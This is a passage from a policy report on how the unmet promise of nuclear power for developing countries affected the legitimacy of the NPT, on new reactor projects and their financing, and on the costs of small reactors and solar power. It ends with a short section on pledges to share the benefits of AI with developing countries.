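Imported oil would also have left these countries exposed. Its price had quadrupled within months in 1973 and 1974, and it was bulky to store. To match Tarapur's output in 1977, an oil-fired station would have needed about 3 million barrels of oil, or more than 400,000 tonnes, while Tarapur needed some 20 tonnes of enriched uranium. A country can store several years' supply of uranium in a warehouse. But oil had many sellers, and they did not ask to inspect the buyer's laboratories. In any case, India's main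 alternatives to nuclear power were its own coal and hydropower.

The KANUPP reactor was too small to make much difference to Pakistan's energy supply. By the late 1990s it would have provided about 0.7% of the country's generating capacity even at full power, and Mian calculates that cutting grid losses from about 23% to 20% would have replaced it. In the decade to about 2012, domestic wells met only 16% to 21% of Pakistan's oil consumption, according to the IAEA.

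## How the shortfall affected the nuclear order's legitimacy, 1968 to 2026

India and Pakistan protested against supplier cut-offs, but they never joined the NPT. Most developing countries did join, and although the treaty promised them cooperation on peaceful uses, few of them ever got a power plant. Their attitude to the NPT, the IAEA and the suppliers' export rules is therefore a better test of how much the shortfall damaged the nuclear order's legitimacy.

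### How to recognise a loss of legitimacy

An arrangement has legitimacy if the governments subject to it accept it as rightful, rather than complying only out of interest or fear. Outsiders cannot observe this acceptance directly, but a government that stops accepting an arrangement may complain in public, refuse to join, withhold votes or money, break the rules, or leave.

Diplomatic complaints are weak evidence that the shortfall damaged the nuclear order's legitimacy, because diplomats risk almost nothing by complaining and may win more aid. A government that accuses a supplier of breaching the NPT is also appealing to the treaty as a valid standard, which suggests some acceptance of it. Staying in the treaty is weak evidence of consent, because a country that left would lose most of its nuclear suppliers and alarm its neighbours. The best evidence of damage would be action that hurt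 a country's own interests, taken mainly by the countries that had received least.

### What Article IV requires

Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty affirms the "inalienable right" of all parties to develop and use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes, without discrimination, as long as they comply with Articles I and II, which ban the transfer and acquisition of nuclear weapons. All parties agree to facilitate "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information. Parties "in a position to do so" must also help to develop peaceful uses, especially in non-nuclear-weapon states that have joined the treaty, with "due consideration" for developing areas.

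These duties are real but vague. A supplier that refused all nuclear trade with a law-abiding member for no reason would struggle to defend the refusal. But the article does not specify who decides what is "possible", or who pays. Article III adds that members may export nuclear materials and equipment only under safeguards, and that safeguards must not hamper economic development. A supplier that refuses a sale and a buyer that protests can therefore both cite the treaty.

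Rich and poor countries both shaped this wording. Fischer records that West Germany, Japan and Italy wanted formal commitments that the treaty would not impede their nuclear trade or block their access to enrichment and reprocessing. Developing countries wanted assurances about their need for nuclear technology and a share in any benefits of "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which some engineers hoped to use for excavation. By mid-1968 the United States and the Soviet Union had largely accepted these demands. Article V promised the benefits of such explosions at low cost, but no nuclear power ever carried one out for another member. This caused little resentment because governments had lost interest in the explosions.

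Countries still dispute whether the treaty gives them a right to enrichment and reprocessing. In a 2026 debate transcribed by the United Nations (2026), Britain said that the treaty gives no standalone right to either. Iran replied that the treaty sets no limit on how far a country may enrich uranium. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties (2026), the NPT members that belong to a large bloc of mostly developing countries, claims a sovereign right to the full fuel cycle. The treaty mentions neither technology. Britain is correct that the right is conditional, but the condition is a ban on weapons, which a country with a convincing civilian purpose could meet. However, a country's right to build an enrichment plant does not oblige other countries or companies to sell it one.

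### Requests for guarantees, 1968 to 1987

Developing countries' distrust of the nuclear order was evident before the power plant forecasts of the 1970s failed. Pakistan and Yugoslavia were the chief sponsors of a conference of non-nuclear-weapon states in 1968, shortly after the NPT opened for signature. They held it in Geneva to keep their distance from the IAEA, which they thought the superpowers influenced too much. The delegates wanted credible protection from nuclear threats in return for giving up the bomb. In June the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had offered, through the UN Security Council, to seek help for any treaty member that suffered a nuclear attack, but they had not promised to refrain from such attacks themselves. The conference could not strengthen Article IV either, because governments were already signing the treaty.

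At the NPT's first review conference, in 1975, developing members asked for better treatment than countries outside the treaty received. The final declaration recommended that suppliers give weight to treaty membership when deciding on exports, finance and aid. But the Nuclear Suppliers Group's first guidelines, issued soon afterwards, did not distinguish between treaty members and non-members.

Many developing countries sharply criticised those guidelines at the second review conference, in 1980. Some members thought the guidelines violated the right to the fullest possible exchange. The suppliers had met in private, at France's insistence, which increased the suspicion. Critics also objected to the American Nuclear Non-Proliferation Act of 1978. Switzerland, though a rich country, joined them because it was struggling to get American consent to reprocess its used fuel.

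Even so, the committee on peaceful uses drafted a report that all its members could accept. The conference failed because the United States and Britain resisted prompt negotiations on a complete ban on nuclear tests. Five years later, the third review conference agreed on a final declaration. Fischer thought that by then setbacks in nuclear power and worry about the spread of weapons had made governments value the IAEA's services more.

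The IAEA's Committee on Assurances of Supply began its discussions in June 1980. It grew out of a 66-country study of nuclear fuel that President Carter launched in 1977. The study recommended long-term supply guarantees linked to effective safeguards. On the committee, importers outside the NPT wanted as few export restrictions as possible, and some would have been glad to drop IAEA safeguards entirely. Several NPT members still resented the American Act, which they saw as an arbitrary demand to change contracts already in force.

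The main suppliers insisted on safeguards for whatever they sold and any nuclear material made with it. The United States, Canada, Australia and the Scandinavian countries went further and wanted full-scope safeguards. Fischer concludes that the committee had "little to show for its pains". By 1995 a buyers' market in nuclear energy had solved much of the problem anyway, and most countries could obtain fuel or a power plant if they accepted full inspection and could pay.

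In March 1987 a United Nations conference on cooperation in peaceful nuclear uses opened in Geneva. Developing countries hoped for principles that every state would accept. The delegates could not agree on what conditions suppliers might impose, and adopted no such principles. Fischer calls the results "meagre".

### Money for inspectors and money for aid

Developing countries had more success over the IAEA's budget, because suppliers needed their cooperation to pay for more inspections. The NPT greatly increased the agency's safeguards work, mostly in industrial countries, which had most of the nuclear material. Richer members agreed to separate safeguards from the rest of the regular budget and froze poorer members' safeguards contributions at the level before the treaty entered into force in 1970.

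For the smallest countries this was mainly a matter of principle, but the larger developing countries had much more money at stake. Safeguards cost $86.2 million in 1996. Without the shield, a country paying 0.01% of the budget would have owed about $8,600 of that, and one paying 1% would have owed about $860,000.

Many developing countries also pressed for a "balance" between spending on safeguards and spending on technical cooperation. The richer members accepted regular increases in the target for the Technical Cooperation Fund, which grew from $13.3 million in 1980 to $60.3 million in 1995. The safeguards budget stayed frozen in real terms. Fischer's figures for 1996 show how the agency divided its money among its main kinds of work:

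| Work | Regular budget | Technical cooperation | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safeguards | $86.2 million | – | $86.2 million |
| Isotopes, radiation and research reactors | $31.5 million | $38.2 million | $69.7 million |
| Safety and waste | $21.1 million | $11.9 million | $33.0 million |
| Nuclear power and comparisons with other energy | $8.3 million | $2.3 million | $10.6 million |

Safeguards still cost much more than technical cooperation, which came to $52.4 million. Nuclear power, which Eisenhower had singled out for power-starved areas, accounted for about 5% of the total.

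Fischer sees no logical connection between the two budgets, since aid and inspection meet different needs. He adds that the freeze made inspectors increasingly dependent on grants and staff from individual governments, which weakened the agency's independence. This is the clearest case of developing countries' discontent harming the nuclear order, though richer members were also partly responsible for the freeze. They had to cover any increase in safeguards spending themselves, and they favoured zero growth in the regular budget.

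The aid probably won some acceptance too. Fischer argues that many governments would regard the IAEA chiefly as an instrument of the nuclear-weapon states if it only carried out inspections. In his view, technical cooperation "softened the image of a guardian who was strict with the weak". Donors may have agreed, since aid resources began to rise again in 1993, as the conference on extending the NPT approached. However, the preceding fall was largely due to the collapse of the rouble, and some recovery was likely anyway.

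### Who stayed out, broke the rules or left

The NPT has 191 parties, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). Israel, India and Pakistan have nuclear weapons and never joined. Argentina and Brazil are more useful cases for judging how the shortfall affected the treaty's legitimacy. Argentina stayed out until 1995 and Brazil until 1998 because they objected both to the treaty's inequality and to restrictions on technology. Both already had power reactors when they joined.

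The pattern was similar in 1979, when the IAEA's board voted 22 to 3 to require countries receiving its aid to promise not to use it for nuclear explosives. Argentina, Brazil and India voted against, while Guatemala, South Korea, Tanzania and Venezuela abstained. The three opponents had some of the most advanced nuclear programmes in the developing world. Most of the countries that had received least joined the NPT and stayed in it. This is evidence against the idea that countries defied the nuclear order simply because they had received little, though countries without a nuclear industry also gave up less by joining.

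The countries that broke the rules do not fit such a link either. Iraq had bought a large research reactor from France, and its secret weapons programme relied heavily on parts from members of the Nuclear Suppliers Group. Iran comes closest to justifying its conduct by a grievance about supply, as it has long said that Western refusals forced it to acquire enrichment technology discreetly. That might explain some of the secrecy, but not why Iran enriched uranium to 60%, far above what a power reactor needs.

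North Korea is the only country to have announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which it did in 2003. One of its complaints was the delay in building two power reactors promised under a 1994 agreement with the United States. But the IAEA had found North Korea in breach of its safeguards agreement before the reactors were offered, so the delay cannot have been the original cause of the dispute.

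### The extension of 1995 and other causes of discontent

The NPT was due to run for 25 years, after which its members had to decide whether to extend it. In May 1995 they extended it indefinitely. This required only a majority, and once it was clear that one existed, the conference made the decision without a vote, so there is no count of the governments that accepted it reluctantly. But if governments had been angry enough about peaceful uses to threaten the treaty, the conference was their best opportunity to do so.

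Developing countries attached conditions to their support. Fischer describes the implicit condition as the eventual elimination of all nuclear weapons. Tariq Rauf, a former IAEA official, emphasises a resolution calling for a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction, which he describes in *The Bomb Wins Again* (2026) as an essential part of the package that persuaded Arab states to agree. Neither Fischer nor Rauf lists a larger supply of power plants as a condition.

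The package did cover nuclear trade, with a provision that new supply contracts should require full-scope safeguards. This rule also protected NPT members against outsiders getting equal terms. The Non-Aligned members reaffirmed it in 2024, according to a United Nations record of a preparatory meeting. But in 2008 the Nuclear Suppliers Group had exempted India from the group's own version of the rule. A developing country that had accepted full inspection could reasonably feel cheated, even if it had never planned to buy a reactor.

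Disarmament has caused more open conflict. The table shows which review conferences agreed on a final document and the main obstacles at those that did not. For the last three failures, it follows Flatoff and Kimball (2026), in *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes*:

| Conference | Agreed review document? | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| 1975 | Yes | – |
| 1980 | No | Nuclear test ban |
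| 1985 | Yes | – |
| 1990 | No | Nuclear test ban |
| 1995 | No, but extended the treaty | Disarmament |
| 2000 | Yes | – |
| 2005 | No | Disarmament pledges, the Middle East and Iran |
| 2010 | Yes | – |
| 2015 | No | Proposed conference on a Middle East weapons-free zone |
| 2022 | No | Russian-occupied nuclear plant in Ukraine |
| 2026 | No | Iran |

No conference failed mainly over aid or the supply of power plants. The disputes about Iran involved its claim to a right to enrich uranium but were not about a lack of help for poor countries.

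Dissatisfied governments have also put more effort into disarmament than into solving the supply problem. In 2017, 122 states voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons, and 99 had joined it by May 2026, Rauf reports. The comparison is a little unfair, since countries without reactors to sell could not have solved the supply problem by signing a treaty with one another. But a working paper for the 2026 conference, which Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs (2026) published for a group of states from several regions, also treated disarmament as the bigger problem, calling progress on earlier commitments inadequate, "particularly under the disarmament pillar".

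Unequal status is harder to separate from the question of technology. In the late 1960s the United States and Britain offered to put their own civilian plants under safeguards, to soften the difference between the nuclear-weapon states and the members that had to accept inspection. The IAEA could afford to inspect only a few of these plants. Fischer notes that developing countries seemed to have no strong objections to the inspections planned for chemical weapons and nuclear tests, which apply equally to every member. This suggests that they minded the inequality more than the inspections, though Fischer was writing in 1997, when those systems had barely begun to operate.

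Some of the resentment was about influence over the IAEA rather than electricity. African, Middle Eastern and South Asian governments complained for years that they had too few seats on the agency's board. In 1977 they asked for five more, and 20 years later they still had not received them.

The shortfall's effect cannot be isolated because the lack of power plants built up over decades, alongside debt, cheap oil and slow disarmament. The effect of the export rules is easier to assess because they changed at known dates and critics in 1980 attacked them by name. The lack of plants probably made governments more inclined to suspect that suppliers were using non-proliferation as an excuse to keep technology for themselves. But there is no clear case of a government refusing to join the NPT, breaking its rules or leaving it mainly because it had not received a power plant.

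### The 2026 review conference

The complaints continued after supply became easier. The Group of Non-Aligned States Parties repeated them in *The inalienable right to develop research, production and uses of nuclear energy* (2025), having submitted papers with the same title in 2023 and 2024. Reaching Critical Will's *Working papers submitted to the 2023 NPT Preparatory Committee* lists the 2023 paper. These repeated submissions show how well the bloc coordinates, but they are poor evidence that discontent is growing.

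At the conference in New York, which opened on 27 April 2026, the Group of Non-Aligned States Parties called peaceful cooperation part of the "grand bargain" behind the treaty. It asked for an end to undue export restrictions and for a larger, more predictable aid fund. It also said the arrival of small modular reactors, which manufacturers would build largely in factories, should not bring new conditions for developing countries. Its complaints were mainly about access and money, and it did not accuse anyone of failing to deliver the power plants forecast in the 1970s.

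Rauf describes the bargain differently, as one in which most countries promised to forgo the bomb if the five that have it would disarm. The treaty's text supports both versions. A government that cares mostly about disarmament can therefore regard the bargain as broken even if it is satisfied with the technical aid it has received.

Cameroon made some of the most specific requests in the debate on peaceful uses. It wanted governments to justify under the treaty any measure that limited the right to nuclear energy, and to submit these measures to periodic review. It also asked for assured funding for technical cooperation, without conditions unrelated to safeguards. China supported removing "excessive and unreasonable restrictions", in the words of the United Nations transcript. Brazil and Argentina objected to a demand for the "highest levels" of safety and security and preferred "appropriate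 and effective levels".

The suppliers conceded little on export controls. Canada said the controls were "not undue constraints" and made peaceful trade easier, and Norway and Japan argued similarly. Britain did propose that members mobilise more people and resources for peaceful uses, including expertise from industry. Supporters of the present system can also point to the high number of countries in IAEA technical cooperation, as the Vienna Group of Ten (2024), a group of mostly Western states, did in a working paper. That number is good evidence that governments find the programme worth joining, but it does not show whether they think it generous enough.

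These disagreements did not decide the outcome. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, announced on 22 May that there was no consensus. According to Flatoff and Kimball, the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected it and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its nuclear sites. The nuclear-weapon states had also worked together to remove specific disarmament commitments. *One Day To Go* (Elbahtimy 2026), an analysis of the near-final draft, discusses changes on arms control, Ukraine, Iran and the review process, but none on aid or export controls.

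Six months after the 2026 review conference, Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on from the 2026 Non-Proliferation*, listed peaceful uses, disarmament and non-proliferation as areas where members still disagreed. The conference's last draft had kept a section on peaceful uses, but Viet never put the document forward for adoption, so developing countries left New York without even an agreed text on the subject. The next review conference is due in 2031.

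## New nuclear projects in developing countries, 2006 to 2026

Bangladesh generated its first nuclear electricity six months after the New York conference ended. Rooppur 1, a Russian-built reactor about 160 kilometres from Dhaka, joined the grid on 17 November 2026. Only two other developing countries had acquired a first power reactor since 2006. Iran connected Bushehr in 2011, 36 years after construction began, and the United Arab Emirates connected the first of its four reactors in 2020.

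### Who has power reactors

The table covers Latin America, Africa and Asia, excluding Japan, South Korea and the former Soviet republics. Most figures come from the World Nuclear Association's *World Nuclear Power Reactors & Uranium Requirements*, an October 2026 compilation that relies mainly on IAEA data. The capacity of Rooppur 1 comes from the IAEA's *Nuclear Power Status 2024*.

| Country | Reactors | Net capacity, MW(e) | Share of electricity, 2025 |
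|---|---|---|---|
| China | 65 | 65,085 | 5.0% |
| India | 24 | 7,935 | 3.2% |
| UAE | 4 | 5,348 | 22.0% |
| Pakistan | 6 | 3,262 | 16.5% |
| Brazil | 2 | 1,884 | 2.2% |
| South Africa | 2 | 1,854 | 5.5% |
| Argentina | 3 | 1,631 | 7.3% |
| Mexico | 2 | 1,552 | 3.9% |
| Bangladesh | 1 | 1,080 | 0% |
| Iran | 1 | 915 | 1.3% |
| **Total** | **110** | **90,546** | |
| **Without China and India** | **21** | **17,526** | |

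These ten countries have 22% of the world's nuclear capacity. The eight other than China and India have 4%, and nearly a third of that is in the UAE, a rich country. Africa's only working nuclear power plant is in South Africa and dates from the 1980s. South-East Asia has none.

The IAEA's *In Operation & Suspended Operation* gave lower figures in January 2026, listing 58 reactors in China and 21 in India, with another four suspended in India. China has connected at least five more to the grid since then. GRS, a German reactor safety organisation, also points out that governments report their own data to the agency, sometimes late.

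In 1975, Goodman and Krymm forecast that developing countries, including South Korea but not mainland China, would have 360,000 MW(e) of nuclear capacity by 2000. A quarter of a century after that date, roughly the same group of countries has about 51,000 MW(e), a seventh of the forecast.

More recent plans have also gone badly. POWER's *A Nuclear Status and Trend Overview* (2014) described progress in 2013 towards first nuclear plants in Bangladesh, Jordan, Turkey and Vietnam. Of the four, only Bangladesh had a reactor running by November 2026. Jordan dropped its Russian project in 2018 because of the cost of finance. Vietnam cancelled its plants in 2016 but has since revived the idea. Turkey is building a plant at Akkuyu but has not begun the one at Sinop that it was discussing with Japan in 2013.

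### Barakah

In December 2009 the UAE chose a consortium led by the Korea Electric Power Corporation (KEPCO) to build four 1,400 MW(e) reactors at Barakah, on the Gulf coast. South Korea, which had been on the IAEA's list of customers in 1973, was now exporting reactors.

The contract was worth about $20 billion. By 2016 the project's budget was $24.4 billion. The government of Abu Dhabi lent $16.2 billion of this and South Korea's export bank lent $2.5 billion. KEPCO also took an 18% stake in the company that owns the plant. Unit 1 was due in 2017 but first supplied the grid in August 2020, partly because its operators needed more training. Unit 4 followed in 2024.

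Barakah shows that a newcomer can build a large plant within 15 years of signing the contract and run it well. But the UAE could pay for most of the plant and absorb a three-year delay that would have been very expensive for a poorer borrower. The UAE also gave up enrichment and reprocessing in a 2009 agreement with the United States, so it has to buy its fuel abroad. A KEPCO subsidiary made the fuel for the first 12 operating cycles and has agreed to supply six more, according to World Nuclear News' *Korea to supply more nuclear fuel for Barakah* (2026).

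On 17 May 2026 a drone strike cut the outside power supply to unit 3 of the UAE's Barakah plant. EconoTimes' *Gargash Welcomes IAEA Review of UAE's Barakah Plant Response* (2026) reported that an IAEA mission later praised the plant's response but called for stronger emergency readiness.

### Rooppur, Akkuyu and El Dabaa

Rosatom, Russia's state nuclear corporation, is building the other three projects, all with 1,200 MW(e) reactors. According to the IEA's *Global Energy Review 2026* (2026), 94% of the reactors on which construction started in the past decade were of Chinese or Russian design.

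| | Rooppur, Bangladesh | Akkuyu, Turkey | El Dabaa, Egypt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reactors | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Price | $12.65 billion | about $20 billion | $25 billion or more |
| Finance | Russian loan for 90% | Rosatom owns the plant | Russian loans for most of the cost |
| Construction began | 2017 | 2018 | 2022 |
| First unit originally due | 2023 | 2023 | 2026 |
| First unit, late 2026 | Connected, on trial | Awaiting fuel | Due in 2028 |

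Pakistan's government picked the Rooppur site in 1963, when Bangladesh was still East Pakistan. Bangladesh signed the main contract in December 2015. The first unit reached the grid at 350 MW(e) and will undergo a ten-month trial before it sells power at full capacity, according to World Nuclear News' *Bangladesh's Rooppur 1 supplies country's first nuclear energy* (2026). The World Nuclear Association expects the second unit to start up in 2027. The pandemic, payment problems and late transmission lines slowed the work.

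Rosatom is paying for the Akkuyu plant, owns it and will run it. Turkey has promised to buy about half of the output for 15 years at 12.35 US cents per kilowatt-hour. The 2010 agreement set a target of seven years from the last construction permit to the opening of the first unit. Turkey licensed construction of that unit in 2018, and in September 2026 it was still being tested with dummy fuel. World Nuclear News' *Akkuyu 1 set for next stage of pre-commissioning activities* (2026) reported that Rosatom's head, Alexei Likhachev, hoped to obtain an operating licence and begin launch operations by the end of the year. Rooppur 1 took seven months to go from operating licence to grid connection, so mid-2027 looks a more realistic date for Akkuyu's first electricity.

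El Dabaa is to have about 4,400 MW(e) of net capacity, close to the 4,200 MW(e) that the IAEA's 1973 survey forecast for Egypt in the 1980s. The plant's cost is unclear. In October 2026 President Vladimir Putin put it at $25 billion, including $23.5 billion in long-term Russian loans, according to Kommersant's *В «Росатоме» рассказали о ходе строительства АЭС «Эль-Дабаа» в Египте* (2026). But under the terms announced a decade earlier, the loan alone was to be $25 billion and cover 85% of the cost, which implies a total of about $29 billion.

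The schedule is also optimistic. Xinhua's *Egypt says 1st nuclear power plant on track for 2028 grid connection* (2026) reports that Likhachev expects the first unit to supply the grid in 2028 and the other three by 2030. In June, Egypt's electricity minister said the first unit would be finished in 2029, according to Prime's *Первый энергоблок АЭС "Эль-Дабаа" достроят в 2029 году* (2026). Workers poured the unit's first concrete in July 2022, so if it takes as long as Rooppur 1, it will open in 2031.

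### What Russian finance solves

Rooppur's price is about $5,300 per kilowatt, and the first unit took nine years to build. With 40 years to repay and a capacity factor of 85%, capital would cost $109 per MWh at 10% interest but $42 at 4%. Russia capped the interest on Bangladesh's loan at 4%, and Egypt's rate is 3%. Bangladesh has 28 years to repay, so its instalments will be larger than in this calculation. Even so, few private lenders would have offered either country terms close to these.

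The buyer must still repay the loans if the plant is late or runs badly. Bangladesh would owe about $455 million a year in interest on the full $11.4 billion. Turkey is better protected because Rosatom owns Akkuyu and Turkey pays only for the electricity it receives, so Rosatom bears the cost of the delay. In return, Turkey has agreed to a high price and let a foreign state own a plant that should meet about 10% of its demand.

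This arrangement solves the financing problem only for governments that Russia wants as partners. The United States made a similar choice of partner when it lent India the money for Tarapur.

### What the buyer takes on

A supplier that also lends, trains and provides the fuel has several kinds of leverage. Under the El Dabaa contracts, Rosatom will supply fuel for the plant's whole life, provide storage for used fuel, and help with training and maintenance for the first ten years, according to World Nuclear News' *Rosatom and Egypt discussing more potential units* (2026). As long as Russia keeps its word, Egypt is in a better position than Tarapur was after 1974, but it also depends on Russia for much more than India ever depended on the United States for.

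Changing fuel suppliers is possible but slow. According to POWER, the IAEA warned in its 2013 annual report that mixing fuel from different makers in one reactor core causes technical and regulatory difficulties. Ukraine has replaced Russian fuel with Westinghouse's in its older Russian-designed reactors after years of testing, but those reactors are a different model from the ones at Rooppur, Akkuyu and El Dabaa.

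A supplier can also be cut off from payments and equipment. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, sanctions made it hard for Bangladesh to pay Rosatom in dollars, and the two sides agreed to use Chinese yuan. At Akkuyu, Siemens Energy withheld electrical equipment and Rosatom had to order replacements from China. Besides the risk of a dispute with their supplier, which buyers already faced in the 1970s, they now face the risk of disputes between their supplier and other countries.

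Canary Media calls reactors "century-long commitments" to the vendor country, counting construction, operation and dismantling. That is somewhat exaggerated, since India and Pakistan both kept plants running after their suppliers left, though the output of Pakistan's plant, KANUPP, was poor.

### The World Bank's return

The World Bank has lent money for one nuclear power plant, in Italy, in 1959. It later refused to finance nuclear power, and in June 2025 its board agreed to end that refusal. The bank's president, Ajay Banga, told staff that the bank would help countries extend the lives of existing reactors, improve the grids around them, and speed up development of small modular reactors. The bank signed an agreement with the IAEA that month to draw on the agency's expertise.

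Life extension is a sensible place to start, because the expensive part of the plant is already built. But it can help only countries that already have nuclear plants, and South Africa is the only one in Africa. Banga did not offer to pay for large new plants like Rooppur, and the bank could not afford many of them. The bank may be more useful as an adviser whose approval reassures other lenders. For a poor country without a reactor, the value of the new policy depends mostly on whether small reactors turn out to be affordable.

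### Small modular reactors

Small modular reactors usually produce up to about 300 MW(e) each. Supporters say small units will suit small grids, cost little enough for poor governments to borrow the money, take less time to build, and get cheaper as factories make more of them. OGN's *IAEA raises nuclear growth outlook* reports an IAEA projection in which these reactors provide 24% of new nuclear capacity by 2050, but the agency's forecasts for developing countries have been far too high before.

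The first two claims about grids and total price are true by arithmetic. The cost per kilowatt is the difficulty, as it was in the IAEA's search for small plants from 1958 onwards:

| Plant | Size, MW(e) | Price | Price per kW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rooppur, Bangladesh | 2,400 | $12.65 billion | $5,300 |
| Vogtle 3 and 4, United States | 2,234 | $35 billion | $15,700 |
| Four small units at Darlington, Canada | 1,200 | about $15 billion | $12,500 |
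| Six small units in Idaho, cancelled | 462 | $9.3 billion | $20,100 |

Darlington's price is Ontario's 2025 estimate, which includes interest and a reserve for overruns, while Rooppur's is a contract price. North American labour is also expensive. Darlington's price compares well with Vogtle's, so small reactors need not cost more than large ones in the same part of the world. But construction of the first Darlington unit began only in June 2026, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in the World Today*, and by November its owner was preparing to revise the cost and timetable. The American company NuScale's Idaho project was cancelled in 2023 after its estimated cost rose from an earlier $5.3 billion and too few local utilities signed up.

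At 10% interest, building a reactor in four years instead of nine would cut its capital cost by 23%, which would not make up for a price per kilowatt twice as high. Factory production might make up for it if there were enough orders. If each doubling of the number built lowers the cost by 10%, halving the cost takes about 96 units of one design. No design has that many orders, and dozens of companies are competing for the few orders that exist.

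Developing countries have ordered very few small reactors. Argentina began building Carem, a reactor of about 30 MW(e), in 2014, but construction is suspended. Uzbekistan signed a contract in 2024 for six Russian units of 55 MW(e), then changed its plan to two of those and two of about 1,000 MW(e). The IAEA's search for small reactors in the 1960s failed because of the same shift towards bigger units. Turkey aims to have 5,000 MW(e) of small reactors by 2050, while Indonesia and Myanmar have proposals with very uncertain dates. By the World Nuclear Association's count, no small reactor was under construction in a country new to nuclear power in October 2026.

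Russia runs a floating plant with two 32 MW(e) reactors in the Arctic, so the technology works. The case for the plant is much like the one the IAEA made for small reactors in 1959, because it serves a remote port where the alternatives are very expensive.

### Grids, staff and permission

Many grids have outgrown the old size limit. A 1,200 MW(e) reactor needs a grid of about 12,000 MW under the one-tenth rule, and Bangladesh, Egypt and Turkey all have at least twice that. But demand in Bangladesh can fall below 10,000 MW on a winter night, and one Rooppur unit at full power would then supply more than 12% of it. Only a handful of African countries have a grid large enough for such a reactor. A 300 MW(e) unit needs about 3,000 MW, which would still exclude many of the poorest countries.

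The Philippine grid has grown substantially since 1979, when Bataan's 620 MW(e) would have been 18% of capacity on the Luzon grid. Luzon's peak demand passed 14,000 MW in 2024, so the same reactor would now supply less than 5% of it. In October 2024 South Korea's state nuclear company agreed to study whether the mothballed plant could be repaired. The agreement did not commit anyone to pay for repairs, and the site's earthquake and volcano risks have not changed.

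Getting permission to buy a reactor is a smaller obstacle than it was for India or Pakistan. The UAE, Bangladesh, Turkey and Egypt all belong to the NPT and accept full IAEA inspection, and each found a willing supplier. Trained staff remain scarce, as the delay at Barakah showed. Rosatom's training helps, but it ties operators to Rosatom's methods. Construction is no faster than before. KANUPP took about seven years from contract to service, and Rooppur 1 took 11 years to produce its first electricity.

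### Solar power and batteries

In the 1970s the main alternatives to a reactor were oil, coal and dams. Solar power was far too expensive. By 2024 the average solar farm worldwide cost about $700 per kilowatt, and by late 2025 installing a large battery outside China and the United States cost about $125 per kilowatt-hour of storage.

Suppose a solar farm has a capacity factor of 20%, lasts 25 years and stores half of its output in batteries that last 20 years and lose a tenth of what they store. Its capital cost per MWh compares with Rooppur's as follows:

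| | 4% interest | 10% interest |
|---|---|---|
| Reactor at Rooppur's price, nine-year build | $42 | $109 |
| Solar farm with half its output stored | $40 | $67 |

The solar farm needs no fuel and fewer staff. With cheap Russian credit, the two cost nearly the same, but at the rates a poor country would otherwise pay, solar is much cheaper, mainly because it can open within a year or so. If weaker sun lowers the capacity factor to 15%, the solar figures rise to $49 and $83.

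The comparison favors solar because half a day's storage covers the evening but not a week of monsoon cloud, when a reactor would run as usual. Supplying steady power from sunlight takes a much larger solar farm and battery, and Bangladesh has little spare land. In January 2025 Abu Dhabi announced a solar and battery project designed to deliver 1,000 MW around the clock for about $6 billion. It would cost somewhat more per kilowatt than Barakah did, despite being in one of the sunniest places in the world, but its developers planned to finish it in 2027.

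Countries now buy far more solar and wind power than nuclear. About 793,000 MW of solar and wind capacity opened worldwide in 2025, against 4,400 MW of nuclear, according to WISE International (2026), an anti-nuclear group citing the World Nuclear Industry Status Report. That is about 180 times as much capacity, but the difference in electricity generated is closer to 40 times because reactors run far more of the time. Much of the new solar and wind capacity is in China.

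Pakistan has both nuclear and solar power. In 2024 it imported about 17,000 MW of solar panels, mostly for households, farms and businesses that were tired of expensive and unreliable grid power. These buyers did not need a treaty, a state loan or a regulator of 100 people. If all the panels were installed and ran at a capacity factor of 16%, they would generate about 24 billion kilowatt-hours a year, as much as the country's six reactors did in 2025.

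Most of the solar panels come from China, so Pakistan depends on a foreign supplier for solar power too. But panels already installed would keep working if China stopped selling new ones. They can also power villages that the grid does not reach, while any reactor on sale would need a transmission line to do so.

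## Pledges to share the benefits of AI with developing countries, 2018 to 2026

Pakistan's households bought their solar panels without anyone promising them solar power. Much of the AI that people in developing countries use has reached them in a similar way, as free chatbots and downloadable models. Companies and governments have also made a series of pledges to share the gains from AI with developing countries, which policy writers now call the Global South. They often gave no sum of money and rarely specified who would receive what.

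The fullest guide to the subject is *Options and Motivations for International AI Benefit Sharing* (Dennis, Manning et al., 2025), a report from the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British research institute. It defines benefit-sharing as efforts to support and speed up international access to AI's economic or wider social benefits. Supporters variously want to help poor countries grow, let them control their own technology, or win allies.

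### What companies have promised

OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, published a charter in 2018 whose first principle is "broadly distributed benefits". The company aims to build artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that can outperform humans at "most economically valuable work". Google DeepMind's mission is to "ensure AI benefits everyone". Neither statement names a country, a sum or a date. The government of Kenya or Bangladesh would have no grounds to sue if it thought OpenAI had broken its charter, even though the charter reads like a commitment.

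OpenAI's early corporate structure created a firmer obligation. It capped investors' returns, and anything above the cap was to go to a non-profit, which could spend it as it saw fit. The obligation depended on very high profits, however, and promised nothing to developing countries in particular. OpenAI dropped the cap when it reorganised in October 2025. When Dennis and colleagues wrote, no other company in the AI supply chain had a structure that required it to hand over profits above a threshold. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which allows it to weigh the public good against its investors' interests but does not require it to redistribute anything.

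A 2019 proposal called the Windfall Clause would have companies promise in advance to donate part of any profits above a threshold, perhaps set as a share of world output. World output is over $100 trillion a year, so with a threshold of 1% a company would owe nothing until its annual profits passed $1 trillion. A company gives up little by making such a promise while the profits are remote. But it has more reason to back out as the profits get closer, so Dennis and colleagues suggest making the promise legally binding from the start.

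### What governments and the United Nations have promised

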